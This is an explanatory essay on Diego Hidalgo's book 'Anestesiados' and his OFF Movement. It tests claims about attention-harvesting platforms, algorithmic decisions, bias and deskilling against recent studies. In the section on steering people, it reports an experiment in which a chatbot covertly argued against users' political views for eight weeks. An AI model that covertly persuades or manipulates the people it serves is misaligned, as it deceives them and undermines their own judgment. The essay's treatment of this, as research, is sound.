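# Diego Hidalgo on artificial intelligence, algorithmic decisions and transhumanism in "Anestesiados"

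## The book, its author and its main claim

*Anestesiados. La humanidad bajo el imperio de la tecnología* ("Anaesthetised: Humanity under the Empire of Technology") is a 288-page Spanish-language essay by the entrepreneur and activist Diego Hidalgo, published in 2021 by the Madrid publisher Catarata. Hidalgo argues that digital technology dulls people's critical sense while it takes over more and more of their attention, data and decisions. He wants readers to notice how technology directs them, debate it in public, and keep the ability to switch it off, but he does not ask them to give it up.

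The main openly available account of the book is a favourable three-page review in *Teknokultura*, a Spanish journal of digital culture and social movements. Jacinto Gutiérrez-Lorca (2022), in *Reseña/Review (Hidalgo, Diego, “Anestesiados. La humanidad bajo el imperio de la tecnología”)*, calls the book lucid and disputes nothing in it. He quotes three passages with their page numbers (24, 37 and 214) and summarises the rest under four headings of his own. He also cites other authors, such as the historian Yuval Noah Harari on a coming "useless class", often without making clear whether Hidalgo used them or he added them himself. The review therefore conveys Hidalgo's general argument reasonably well, but it is a poor guide to the evidence he offers for each step.

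### Hidalgo's work before and after the book

Hidalgo studied philosophy, politics and economics at Sciences Po in France, then took a master's degree in international relations and a further degree in sociology at Cambridge. He describes his Cambridge research in *Can switching OFF reconnect us all?*, an undated alumni profile from the university. He arrived in 2006, two years after Facebook launched, and chose to study the site's effect on social capital, by which he meant the wealth of relationships in a society. Some people thought the subject trivial, but his supervisor, John Thompson, backed it.

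Hidalgo interviewed students from several colleges and found that they already realised how much Facebook was affecting their relationships. One told him that she ruled out dating anyone without an account, because she found that suspicious. So staying off Facebook could also hurt students, since other people held it against them. Hidalgo also says, some two decades later, that he saw an addictive tendency in Facebook "from the very beginning", but a round of student interviews could hardly have established that.

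He then founded Amovens, which began as a site for sharing car journeys between cities and later let private owners rent out their cars. A Danish company bought it in 2015. According to the university, it has around two and a half million users in Spain and operates in eight European countries. Gutiérrez-Lorca also mentions Spacebee, a platform for renting meeting rooms and classrooms, which Hidalgo co-founded. Hidalgo has therefore built platforms as well as criticized them, though a car-sharing company has less reason than a social network to hold users' attention, because its site has done its job once the user gets into a car.

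Hidalgo returned to the theme of *Anestesiados* in *Retomar el control* (2024) ("Taking Back Control"), a collection of fifty reflections on the digital future from the same publisher. That year he also launched the OFF Movement, a network that campaigns against what it calls digital alienation. According to its *About us* page, the network grew out of the OFF Manifesto, which sets out what its supporters observe, want to avoid and propose.

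The Manifesto was probably written before its formal presentation in February 2024, perhaps in mid-2023. Hidalgo puts the launch in 2024. The English version, the OFF Movement's *Regaining control over digital technology*, opens with a photograph of the presentation, and the numbers 24.02.21 in the file name suggest 21 February 2024. The latest article in the notes to the Spanish version, the OFF Movement's *Retomemos el control sobre la tecnología digital*, dates from 4 June 2023. (The English notes date one article to November 2023, but the Spanish notes date the same article to November 2022, so the later date is probably a slip.) In an undated post, the blogger Tim Boucher compared the Manifesto with the investor Marc Andreessen's manifesto in praise of technology, which came out in October 2023 and which Boucher had read only the night before. If he read Andreessen's manifesto soon after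 it came out, the OFF Movement's text was online by that autumn, but he may have read it months later.

The OFF Movement says that more than 300 prominent figures have signed its Manifesto. Its *Signatories of the Manifesto* page has about two hundred entries for prominent figures, some of them associations, followed by a long list of ordinary supporters. The best-known names come from Spanish public life: Federico Mayor Zaragoza, a former director general of UNESCO; Narcís Serra, a former vice-president of the Spanish government; José María Lassalle, a former secretary of state for digital affairs; and Darío Villanueva, a former director of the Royal Spanish Academy. The British neuroscientist Susan Greenfield also signed, as did a priest, an accountant and several schoolteachers. Only a handful of the signatories work on AI. The list is good evidence that the worry has spread well beyond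 Hidalgo's own circle, but not that the Manifesto's claims about memory or attention are correct.

The movement has remained active since. On its home page, it announces a campaign, begun in Spain in September 2024, against the indiscriminate digitalisation of schools. Its secretary general, the journalist Rommy Artigas, was still writing for its blog in October 2026. In *La vida en x2* ("Life at Double Speed"), Artigas (2026) lists the habits of a hurried age, including two-minute book summaries and emails that people leave to AI to avoid losing time thinking.

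This later material shows how Hidalgo developed his ideas after the book, but it is a poor guide to what he wrote in 2021. For instance, the Manifesto warns that the present course of technology could end in human extinction. The book, according to Gutiérrez-Lorca, is less specific and sketches scenarios of danger to humanity, mainly from rivalry between the great powers over weapons and AI.

### Anaesthesia and the techno-critical stance

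Gutiérrez-Lorca takes the title, "Anestesiados" ("Anaesthetised"), to mean a lethargy in which people live at the mercy of technology. Hidalgo uses the image more specifically on page 24, where he writes of attempts to anaesthetise critical thinking, which he contrasts with "technological" thinking. The word "attempts" suggests that someone is doing this deliberately, and the reviewer does mention corporate interests behind many of the traps in everyday technology.

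In the same sentence on page 24, Hidalgo writes that the book's room for optimism is "tan moderado como necesario" (as moderate as it is necessary), and that how much there is will depend above all on people's own capacity to encourage critical thinking. He ties the outcome to whether people stay alert, and doesn't forecast whether technology will turn out well or badly.

The image of anaesthesia is weak as a claim about the world because it treats contentment as a symptom, so no survey of contented users could count against it. To test the idea, someone would have to show people how a system directs them and then see whether they object or change what they do. Hidalgo's own examples also complicate the image. The Cambridge students knew that Facebook was changing their relationships and kept using it. On page 214, he observes that the internet giants have become so hard to avoid that the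 damage to their reputation does not affect their use at all. People who think badly of a company and use its services anyway are still aware of the problem, but they may find the services too hard to avoid.

Information helps people who are unaware of the problem, but those who are aware of it and cannot leave need an alternative or a law. The recommendations that Gutiérrez-Lorca reports from the end of the book address both situations. Hidalgo wants a ban on the trade in personal data, and rights to have one's data erased and to hold companies to account for fraud. He also advises readers to pay for apps instead of using free ones, to distrust apps designed for small children and to choose browsers that respect privacy.

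Hidalgo calls his position *tecno-crítico*, or techno-critical. He neither rejects technology nor trusts it, and he asks for a public debate about how people use it. Gutiérrez-Lorca stresses that the book does not treat technology or the internet as dangerous in itself and makes everything depend on how people use it. Taken literally, that is hard to reconcile with the rest of the review, in which companies design their products to hold attention for as long as possible and users have no say over the design. The stance makes more sense if the debate covers design as well as use, which is how Hidalgo's later movement interprets it. In its Manifesto, the movement accepts the benefits of technology but objects to the "prevailing paradigm" of its development. It also rejects technological determinism, the belief that technology's course is fixed and people can only watch.

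The techno-critical position has some content, though it can look like a comfortable middle because almost nobody favours using technology uncritically. The debate would seem unnecessary to an enthusiast who thinks the market already gives users what they want, and pointless to a thoroughgoing opponent of technology. The label does not specify which technologies would fail the test after the debate.

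### Solid, liquid and gaseous technology

Hidalgo uses a short three-stage history, which Gutiérrez-Lorca summarises, to explain why alertness has become harder. In the solid stage, technology had a fixed place and time. A desktop computer in the study would be an example. People could easily tell whether they were using it, because stopping meant walking away.

In the liquid stage, technology was no longer bound by those limits. The reviewer gives no example, but the smartphone fits, because people can keep using it as they move from the desk to the dinner table to bed.

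In the gaseous stage, technology merges more closely than before with daily life and the body. The review's examples are augmented-reality contact lenses, which would lay digital images over what the wearer sees, and nanorobots, machines small enough to work inside the body. Gutiérrez-Lorca describes this as the stage people live in now and, a few lines later, as imminent. The inconsistency is understandable, since neither example was an ordinary consumer product in 2021. Smart speakers and fitness bands were, and they would have illustrated the more modest point that technology was already spreading through homes and onto the skin.

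The "off" button matters more with each stage because switching off requires more. People using a desktop computer went offline when they left the room, without having to decide to. A phone is always within reach, so its owner has to decide to switch off again and again. With a sensor in the wall or a lens on the eye, even a firm decision may not be enough, because the device also needs a switch, and whether it has one depends on the manufacturer. The reviewer reports that Hidalgo speaks early in the book of "saving the off button" as the only remaining crack of freedom in private life.

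Hidalgo's later campaigns apply the same idea. The Manifesto asks manufacturers to bring back "off" functions, so that users can consciously switch devices and applications on and off. In OFF February, which Hidalgo modelled on Dry January, the month without alcohol, participants remove social media apps from their phones but may keep their accounts and visit the sites through a browser. Hidalgo told the University of Cambridge that the campaign targets unintentional and compulsive use. Removing the apps makes a liquid technology partly solid again, because people can still reach the network but have to go to it on purpose.

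A button that disconnects one's own device does not stop other people from drawing conclusions about those who are offline, as the student who would not date people without Facebook had already shown in 2006. The problem is harder when a public office takes appointments only through an app. The Manifesto proposes a right to disconnection, which would guarantee non-digital access to services, especially public ones. This goes well beyond a button, because it asks institutions to share the burden of an individual's choice to disconnect.

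The three stages are a rough history. Desktop computers did not disappear when phones arrived, and phones still have a power button. The scheme works better as a scale for rating any device, old or new, by how much effort it takes to withdraw from it.

### What "AI" meant in 2021

A few terms recur in the argument. An algorithm is a set of step-by-step instructions for turning an input, such as a list of posts, into a result, such as the order in which they appear. A recommender system is software that predicts what a user will respond to and uses that prediction to choose what to show. Agency is a person's capacity to form aims, judge and decide for themselves, and act on their decisions. Transhumanism is the view that people may and should use technology to go beyond the biological limits of the human body and mind.

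When Hidalgo published *Anestesiados*, the artificial intelligence that most people encountered in daily life predicted, ranked and classified. It estimated which video a viewer would finish, sorted job applications, matched a face to a photograph or scored a borrower. Programs that could write fluent text existed, but few people outside the field had used one, and OpenAI did not release ChatGPT until November 2022. The examples in Gutiérrez-Lorca's review come from that earlier period: map and shopping apps that monitor their users, China's social credit system, and an algorithm for use in courts.

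The Manifesto falls on the other side of the divide. Its notes repeat an older worry, that people no longer remember telephone numbers, and add that constantly turning to services such as ChatGPT harms their ability to argue. The difference affects how widely the 2021 argument applies. A ranking influences people who may not know it exists, which fits the image of anaesthesia well. Someone who asks a chatbot for advice knows they are asking, and if they lose some of their judgment, they lose it in a different way. Evidence about feeds and scores from Hidalgo's period therefore does not automatically apply to chatbots.

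Hidalgo's argument involves three mechanisms. Platforms capture attention, collect data and use both to steer people's choices. People then delegate judgments to algorithms, which seem more efficient than humans and can end up making the final decision. The last mechanism is the project of surpassing human beings or merging them with machines.

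## How platforms hold attention, collect data and steer choices

On page 37 of *Anestesiados*, Hidalgo writes that the basic aim today is to maximise "el tiempo de consumo", the time people spend consuming. Because companies compete for users' attention, he adds, they try to make users dependent on them. A free social network earns its money from advertisers, and it can sell more advertisements the longer people use it.

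Gutiérrez-Lorca lists ways that platforms hold attention. Notifications bring people back to an app they have closed, and the fear of missing something makes them check it even without a notification. Other users' reactions provide social approval. Someone who gains a follower feels some pressure to follow back. Scrolling brings up one new post after another, which he describes as an artificial stimulus that produces satisfaction. He calls the combined effect "adhesividad" (stickiness) and says it has gradually led people to stop reflecting on what they do.

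Using a platform also produces data. If someone lingers on a video about back pain, the platform records the pause. Its recommender system then predicts that they will watch another, shows them one, and records what they do, which improves the next prediction. A mattress company will pay to reach that person. Companies thus turn data about behaviour into predictions they can sell, a business model that Shoshana Zuboff, the Harvard scholar whose words open the OFF Manifesto, calls surveillance capitalism.

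In Gutiérrez-Lorca's summary, technology ends up satisfying consumers well before they express a wish. This is why he speaks of an "illusion of freedom". Users still choose what to watch, but from a list that a company made to keep them watching, and each choice helps the company make the next list.

Prediction alone does not make freedom an illusion, though. A waiter who knows what a regular customer will order has not made him order it. The argument also requires that the list change what people want or do, in ways they would not have chosen. Researchers can test at least part of this claim by changing the list.

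### Why people stay with companies they distrust

Hidalgo says on page 214 that a worse reputation does not reduce use of the internet giants "at all", although in most markets companies with bad reputations lose customers. One explanation comes from Gutiérrez-Lorca, who points out that large companies surround people with connected services. Someone who uses Gmail soon finds it convenient to use Google Maps, Drive and Keep as well, and has to accept Google's conditions for all of them. Competitors rarely get big enough to offer an alternative before a giant buys or eliminates them. He also finds it paradoxical that users who save money with free apps deprive companies that might have offered a different business model of income.

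He also compares the giants to sovereign states and their users to vassals, and cites Libra, the currency that Facebook announced in 2019. The example now supports his comparison less well, because Facebook and its partners abandoned the project in early 2022 after government regulators resisted it.

A simpler explanation is that people go where their friends are. In France, two-thirds of messaging users chose their service because of such network effects, according to Arcep's *Baromètre du numérique* (2026), an official survey. A user who dislikes a messaging app's owner cannot simply switch to a better app, because their friends would have to move too.

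Recent events partly support Hidalgo. After TikTok's American business passed to new owners on 22 January 2026 and new privacy terms alarmed users, deletions of the app rose by nearly 150% in five days, but active use stayed flat, according to Gadget Review's *Why TikTok’s New “Immigration Status” Tracking Triggered a 150% Uninstall Spike*, citing figures from the analytics firm Sensor Tower. Deletions can rise this much without much effect on active use if few users normally delete the app in a given week.

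Over a longer period, "at all" looks too strong. Axios reported in *Gen Z leads drive away from social media* (2026) that American adults use fewer social media platforms on average than they used to, and that most users posted less in 2024 than in 2020. Still, only 7% of adults under 30 and 12% of those over 65 use none. The decline shows that people can drift away from platforms that once looked unavoidable. It doesn't refute Hidalgo's point about reputation, because boredom or angrier feeds might explain it just as well as distrust.

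### Surveillance by states and families

Gutiérrez-Lorca compares everyday apps with the screens in George Orwell's *1984*, which watch people in their homes and remind them that they are being watched. He writes that map, messaging and shopping apps also monitor people, but without their knowledge. The comparison fits the image of anaesthesia, since Orwell's characters at least know to be careful. He then describes two cases of surveillance, China's social credit system and the Absher app, but his accounts of both need correcting.

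China has no single national score for individuals. Courts, ministries and local governments keep separate records and blacklists, many of which concern companies. The best-known list names people who have not complied with a court judgment, often by failing to pay a debt, and it can stop them from buying plane or high-speed rail tickets. Some cities have tried points schemes for residents. Sesame Credit, which foreign reports often confused with the state system, was a private scheme run by the payments company Ant. In the notes to its Manifesto, the OFF Movement repeats the mistaken claim of a general ranking, citing a news article whose headline states that the system "ranks citizens" and punishes them with slower internet and a ban on flying.

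Absher is a Saudi government app for tasks such as renewing documents and paying fines. It also let a man grant or refuse permission for a woman under his guardianship to travel abroad, and it could alert him when she used her passport at the border. This gave men a great deal of power over women. Gutiérrez-Lorca says the app lets husbands in some Gulf countries know where their wives are at all times, but the alerts covered only border crossings. In August 2019, two years before the book came out, Saudi Arabia allowed women aged 21 and over to travel without a guardian's permission.

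The Chinese court list depends on legal records and Absher on passport records, so neither case shows the attention loop. A woman who had never used a social network could still have needed her guardian's approval on Absher. Both cases do show what authorities and relatives can do with a central record. To connect them with the platforms, Hidalgo would need examples of governments demanding or buying the data that apps collect.

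Facial recognition fits his wider worry better. The OFF Movement argues in the Manifesto's notes that Europeans are horrified by China's smart cameras while accepting similar ones at home as "temporary experiments". Anyone can see a face, but it also reveals identity and perhaps emotion. The Movement fears that software able to read faces will end people's anonymity in the street and build up records whose future use nobody knows. People can leave a phone at home, but they have no "off" button for a camera someone else runs, so only limits on its operator will protect them.

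### What happens when researchers change the feed

The best recent evidence that a feed can steer people comes from a 2023 experiment with 4,965 active American users of X, formerly Twitter. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) report the results in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*. They assigned some users to X's algorithmic feed and others to a chronological one, which shows posts in order of publication. People who moved from the chronological to the algorithmic feed used the platform more. They also became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues that Republicans consider important, such as inflation, immigration and crime, and 5.5 points more likely to call the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable.

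Switching users from the algorithmic feed to a chronological one had little effect, because some had started following conservative activists whose posts the algorithm had shown them more often, and they kept following them after the switch. This bears directly on Hidalgo's "illusion of freedom", since users would see only accounts they had chosen themselves but would have no easy way of telling which of those choices the algorithm had prompted.

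This also helps to explain why earlier experiments on Facebook and Instagram, which restored chronological feeds among other changes, found no effect on political attitudes. The algorithm might already have influenced users before those experiments began. In the newer study, however, the researchers found no effect on which party people said they supported. The University of St.Gallen, where Hodler works, suggests that such identities may take much longer to change than the several weeks the experiment lasted. Following an activist also doesn't show that someone has lost their judgment, since they may simply have discovered an account they like.

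Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) ran a larger experiment, *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, to test whether a different ranking could do some good, and also measured time spent. They recruited 9,386 people who used Facebook, Reddit or X on a computer. From September 2024 to February 2025, a browser extension intercepted the posts each platform was about to show. It left the order unchanged for a control group and applied one of five new rankings for everyone else. These rankings, for instance, moved compassionate posts up and insulting ones down, or inserted news from reliable outlets.

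Taken together, the new rankings reduced hostility between supporters of the two American parties by about 0.03 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers spread). The gap between how warmly people felt towards their own party and the other shrank by 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 100. Users' well-being did not change, and they reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms.

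The new rankings barely affected how long people spent on the platforms. Active use fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, and rose by 0.32 on X. The rise on X doesn't fit well with the idea that algorithms hold attention with great precision. If X's own ranking already kept people there as long as possible, an outsider's ranking should not have kept them longer.

The result suggests that the order of posts affects time spent on platforms less than Hidalgo's argument would lead one to expect. It does not rule out that platforms create habits, because the rest of his list remains untested. The extension did not change notifications, endless scrolling or the pressure to follow back. It also worked only on computers, while most people use social media mainly on phones, and it rearranged only 30 to 50 posts that the platform had already selected.

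Chatbots are another way to steer people. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The other two used an ordinary chatbot, and one of these groups then had a single openly persuasive conversation.

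Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. Hidalgo's argument would suggest the opposite, since influence that people do not notice should be harder to resist.

One explanation is that the covert chatbot could try to persuade people only when its subject came up, and few people spend their evenings discussing economic policy, whereas a platform chooses every subject in its feed. The experiment also tested arguments, although their purpose was hidden. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (2026), the Oxford researcher Felix Simon distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which bypasses that process by deceiving them. Most of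 the techniques on Gutiérrez-Lorca's list give no reasons. A red dot on an icon, for example, may get people to open an app fifty times a day without changing their opinions. The chatbot result therefore weakens the claim that hidden influence easily changes what people believe, but it has little bearing on whether such influence changes how they spend their time.

*Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) describes studies in which AI changed minds more effectively than champion debaters, but finds no evidence of such influence outside those studies. Velez and colleagues suggest this is because a chatbot cannot make anyone sit through an openly persuasive conversation.

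### How anaesthetised people could switch off

Hidalgo's remedies face a difficulty because people who no longer notice that technology directs them have no reason to switch it off. Treating the anaesthesia as intermittent resolves this. Many people know that they scroll too much but forget it late at night, and they can use a clear moment to protect themselves against later lapses. Gutiérrez-Lorca's example of Silicon Valley professionals who limit their own children's use of technology fits this reading, although those parents have unusual knowledge and plenty of money.

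In Calleja's *No quiero que mi epitafio diga que pasé mucho tiempo* (2026), Hidalgo explains that he has never carried a smartphone and uses an old Nokia 3310. He calls smartphones machines of mass distraction, mass data extraction and mass outsourcing of mental faculties. He points out that people can still phone, email, text or visit him. That is a fair answer to anyone who thinks life without WhatsApp is impossible, but Hidalgo's main job is as an embassy counsellor, and he can probably count on others to make the effort, while a new parent at a school where everything happens in a WhatsApp group may not be able to.

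The personal advice in the book has similar limits. Paying for an app removes one reason to collect data, but a company can still track its paying customers. A VPN, which Gutiérrez-Lorca also mentions, hides a user's traffic from the internet provider, but the social network can still track everything the user does while logged in.

Hidalgo's legal proposals would affect people who never read the book, but not all of them address the right problem. A ban on trading personal data would stop brokers from selling profiles. It might barely affect the largest platforms, because a company can rank its feed with its own data and sell advertisers access to an audience without selling the data itself. Gutiérrez-Lorca's summary also mentions the "exploitation" of data, and if the ban covered a company's own use, it would threaten most personalised feeds. A right to deletion is easier to defend, and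 European law has included one since 2018. But it removes only data already collected, and the platform starts collecting again as soon as the person returns.

In the Manifesto, the OFF Movement targets platforms' revenue instead by calling for a ban on micro-targeted advertising, which uses detailed personal profiles to decide who sees which message. In the notes, the movement mentions Cambridge Analytica, the firm that supplied Trump's campaign with psychological data on tens of millions of Facebook users. Argyle and colleagues (2025) found that political messages written by AI changed attitudes, but that tailoring them to the individual made them little more persuasive than one generic message. The fear that such tailoring gives campaigns special power over voters therefore looks exaggerated.

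A better argument for the ban is that micro-targeting makes detailed profiles valuable, so without it companies would have less reason to build them. They would still want people's time, because untargeted advertisements also need viewers. The "off" function that the Movement wants manufacturers to restore could directly reduce the time people spend on their devices, but only if they use it. A feed that stopped after twenty minutes unless the user asked for more would require less willpower.

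The Movement recognises that individual choice is not enough and asks for measures "beyond soft recommendations". But it expects change only if citizens mobilise, and admits that the public currently notices the short-term advantages of technology more than the risks. Political action therefore faces the same difficulty as individual choice, though in a milder form, because a determined minority can sometimes win a law that protects everyone, while a minority that deletes its apps mainly protects itself.

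OFF February relies on people making a decision in a clear moment. Someone who deletes an app on 1 February makes one decision and avoids hundreds of later ones. The organisers exempt WhatsApp because, they explain, it is too intertwined with many people's lives. This exemption applies the point made on page 214.

The OFF Movement's preliminary results for the first edition, in February 2026, report that 85% of participants finished the month without reinstalling an app, and 95% thought the month had improved their mental health, concentration or dealings with others. Only 34% reinstalled no apps afterwards.

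These figures come from people who wanted the campaign to work. The OFF Foundation's *OFF February Barometer* surveyed participants who registered on the campaign's website, using their own reports and no comparison group. Participants had to answer the second half from 1 March on the same device and in the same browser, and were told to keep the tab open throughout. People who gave up halfway had little reason to return and report it.

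There is also some reason to doubt the reported saving of 1 hour 48 minutes a day. Over thirty days it adds up to exactly 54 hours, which is the figure Hidalgo gave the University of Cambridge for the average time people in the UK spend on social media each month. The Movement may have converted that average into a daily saving instead of measuring what participants gained. If so, it assumed that they had been average users and never opened the same sites in a browser, although the rules allowed this.

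The estimate of 1.3 million participants in Spain and France comes from a separate survey of 1,390 people. The two countries have roughly 95 million adults, so the estimate corresponds to about twenty of the people interviewed, and five more or fewer such people would change the total by more than 300,000. A better test would be to have a randomly chosen half of the people who signed up start a month later, and compare the two groups' screen time as recorded by their phones.

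## Handing decisions to algorithms

A recommender system narrows people's options, but they still choose. In Hidalgo's second mechanism, delegation, a system makes a judgment or decision that a person used to make. According to Gutiérrez-Lorca, this begins when algorithms give people a false sense of control, usefulness or efficiency, and people let the systems decide for them.

Delegation becomes a trap only if people also lose practice at making decisions, and with it skill or confidence, until they have to defer to algorithms. Otherwise they could take their decisions back whenever they liked. In its later Manifesto, the OFF Movement warns of an "alarming unlearning" of memory, orientation, reasoning and critical thinking, which makes people more dependent on technology. Neither Gutiérrez-Lorca nor the Movement says outright that deferring becomes the only option, though the argument depends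 on it.

Hidalgo argues that algorithms may advise but should not have the final say, that they carry biases, and that people who rely on them forget how to manage without them. Any of these claims could be true without the others.

### Where algorithms predict better than people

Gutiérrez-Lorca calls it an illusion that an algorithm will always be better than a person. Algorithms do often predict better than experts, though few people would claim they always do. In *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction*, Grove and colleagues (2000) reviewed 136 studies in which experts and formulas predicted the same things, such as a patient's diagnosis or a student's grades. The formulas did clearly better in a third to a half of the studies, depending on the method of counting, and the experts in at most 16%.

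Kleinberg and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, calculated that using an algorithm to choose which defendants to release before trial could cut crime by up to 25% without jailing more people, or jail up to 42% fewer people without increasing crime. These figures come from a simulation on past cases, but they suggest that leaving the decision to judges also harms people.

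Hidalgo argues that algorithms should guide people but not replace them. However, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, analysed 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to help where the person was better than the AI. Where the AI was better, adding a person tended to make the results worse, presumably because people could not tell when to overrule it.

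Medicine has some of the best evidence on combining human judgment with AI. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera, looking for adenomas, benign growths that can turn into cancer. An AI system can mark suspicious spots on the screen while the doctor decides what to remove. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, cites an analysis of 44 randomised trials in which doctors found at least one adenoma in 44.7% of patients with AI and 36.7% without. The benefit looks smaller in ordinary practice. *Exploring the influence of endoscopist characteristics and artificial intelligence on adenoma detection* (2026), which covers 17,604 colonoscopies, reports rates of 29.5% with AI and 27.3% without. Zhou's unit at Stanford tried a system for three months, saw no significant improvement and stopped using it.

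### What a better prediction leaves open

Patients have colonoscopies to avoid cancer, but the extra growths that AI finds are mostly tiny. In the study of 17,604 examinations, AI did not help doctors find more advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, although the randomised trials showed a small increase in the detection of advanced growths. *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening* (2026) reports that doctors using AI also removed 39% more hyperplastic polyps, a type whose removal may do nothing to prevent cancer. The American Gastroenterological Association made no recommendation about these systems in 2025 because the evidence on cancer and deaths was too uncertain.

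Someone had to choose what the system should look for, and it can succeed at finding that even if they chose badly. Obermeyer and colleagues (2019) found a worse case in American hospitals that used an algorithm to select patients for extra care. The algorithm accurately predicted each patient's future medical costs. But the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so Black patients had to be sicker to get the same score. Predicting costs more accurately would not have solved this, because the hospitals needed to predict illness.

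An algorithm's accuracy also doesn't settle who is responsible for its mistakes. A judge who jails someone has to give reasons, and a higher court can reject them. If a program recommended jail, the judge can blame the program, and its maker can reply that it only gave advice.

Having a person make the final decision does not solve this if they approve whatever the algorithm recommends. An institution could instead let an algorithm decide routine cases, accept liability for the algorithm's errors, and let anyone affected appeal to a person who can change the result. Hidalgo's claim is therefore more convincing as a demand that people set the goals and answer for the outcome than as a rule that a person must make every final decision.

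### Bias and the choice of a fairness measure

Gutiérrez-Lorca writes that AI systems have often ended up with strong racist, misogynistic or xenophobic biases. He cites a scientific paper and a magazine article about court algorithms.

The paper, by Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2017), examined word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers so that words from similar contexts end up close together. A program had learned these numbers from a large collection of web pages. Some of the resulting associations were harmless, such as flower names lying closer to pleasant words than insect names did. But European American first names also lay closer to pleasant words than African American ones, and women's names were more closely associated with family, and men's with careers. The program had picked up these associations from ordinary writing, without anyone intending it. The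 study did not test whether any system had used them to treat someone unfairly.

Chatbots work differently, and their developers train them to avoid prejudice. Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, tested eight models, including GPT-4. The models did well when asked directly about prejudice, but reproduced common stereotypes when they had to pair names with words. They also tended to recommend candidates with African, Asian, Hispanic or Arabic names for clerical jobs and those with white-sounding names for supervisory ones. The results show that asking a model for its views is a poor way to check how it will treat people, but they do not show how large the bias is today, because developers have since replaced most of these models.

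The title of the magazine article that Gutiérrez-Lorca cites makes a bolder claim, that a fair court algorithm is impossible. A small example shows the truth in this claim. Suppose a tool predicts who will commit another crime in two groups of 100 people. In each group, it identifies 60% of the people who reoffend, and 60% of the people it flags do reoffend. The groups differ only in how many people reoffend.

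| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffenders | 50 | 20 |
| Reoffenders the tool flags | 30 | 12 |
| Harmless people the tool flags | 20 | 8 |
| Share of warnings that are right | 30 of 50 (60%) | 12 of 20 (60%) |
| Share of harmless people wrongly flagged | 20 of 50 (40%) | 8 of 80 (10%) |

A warning means the same thing in both groups, which seems fair. But a harmless person in group A is four times as likely to get one, which seems very unfair. The tool's designers need not have made any mistake. If *r* is the share of people who reoffend, *f* the share of reoffenders the tool finds and *w* the share of warnings that are right, then the share of harmless people it wrongly flags is

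*r* / (1 − *r*) × *f* × (1 − *w*) / *w*

If *f* and *w* are each the same in both groups, only the first term differs. It is 1 in group A and one quarter in group B. The tool cannot equalise all three measures unless the groups reoffend at the same rate or it makes no false accusations.

In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica objected that COMPAS, a risk tool used in American courts, was unfair to Black defendants. Among defendants who did not reoffend, the tool had wrongly flagged Black people about twice as often as white people. The company that makes COMPAS replied that its scores were about equally reliable for both groups.

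A court could require the tool to wrongly flag only 10% of harmless people in group A, the same share as in group B. Even if the tool still found 30 reoffenders in group A, 30 of its 35 warnings there would then be right (86%), compared with 60% in group B. A real tool would probably also miss more reoffenders in group A, and some of their victims might belong to that group. If a warning leads to jail, a court might care most about protecting harmless people. Wrongly flagging someone does much less damage if the warning leads to an offer of job training. A court can use data to compare the harms of each choice, but not to determine which harms are acceptable.

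The same arithmetic applies to human judges, who cannot predict crime perfectly either. The example is therefore a poor argument for preferring judges to algorithms, but a better one for making whoever uses a tool publish both error rates and defend the choice between them. The count of "reoffenders" also needs checking, because courts usually know only who was arrested again, and police patrol some neighbourhoods more than others.

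### Whether people lose the skills they delegate

A Polish study suggests that doctors may lose skills after they start using AI. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four colonoscopy centres that introduced AI in late 2021 and then used it in some examinations but not others. They compared examinations without AI from the three months before its introduction with those from the three months after. According to Zhou, 19 doctors, who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, found adenomas in 28.4% of patients before the centres introduced AI and in 22.4% of those they examined without it afterwards.

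A six-percentage-point drop in three months is alarming among doctors with an average of 28 years' experience. But the researchers did not randomly assign patients to the two periods, and the two groups differed somewhat. The researchers also did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which strongly affects what they find. The average number of adenomas per examination fell too, but not by a statistically significant amount, and the number of advanced adenomas hardly changed.

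A Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least five millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before AI was introduced, 26.7% with it and 27.2% after its removal. The rate for less experienced doctors rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3% after its removal. Once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, neither group had clearly gained or lost skill compared with the start.

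The two studies may not contradict each other, because the Polish doctors were still using AI in other examinations, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may fade once doctors stop using AI. An earlier experiment found that doctors' eyes moved less across the screen when they used AI. They might or might not keep this habit when working without it. The Norwegian trial cannot rule out a small loss, especially among the less experienced doctors, three of whom did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

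Trainees might even benefit from AI. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that doctors who had trained with AI got better results in later colonoscopies, though they studied only six doctors. At most, all this evidence supports asking doctors to keep doing some examinations without AI. It doesn't support the claim that delegating decisions to algorithms leaves people with no choice but to defer to them.

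Chatbots raise a different problem because students may use them before they have learned a skill. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, Bastani and colleagues (2025) divided nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students into groups for mathematics practice. Students with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot did 48% better on practice problems than those with only their books and notes, but 17% worse on an exam taken without the chatbot. Another group used a version that gave hints, with guidance from teachers, instead of answers. They did 127% better than the book group in practice and about as well in the exam.

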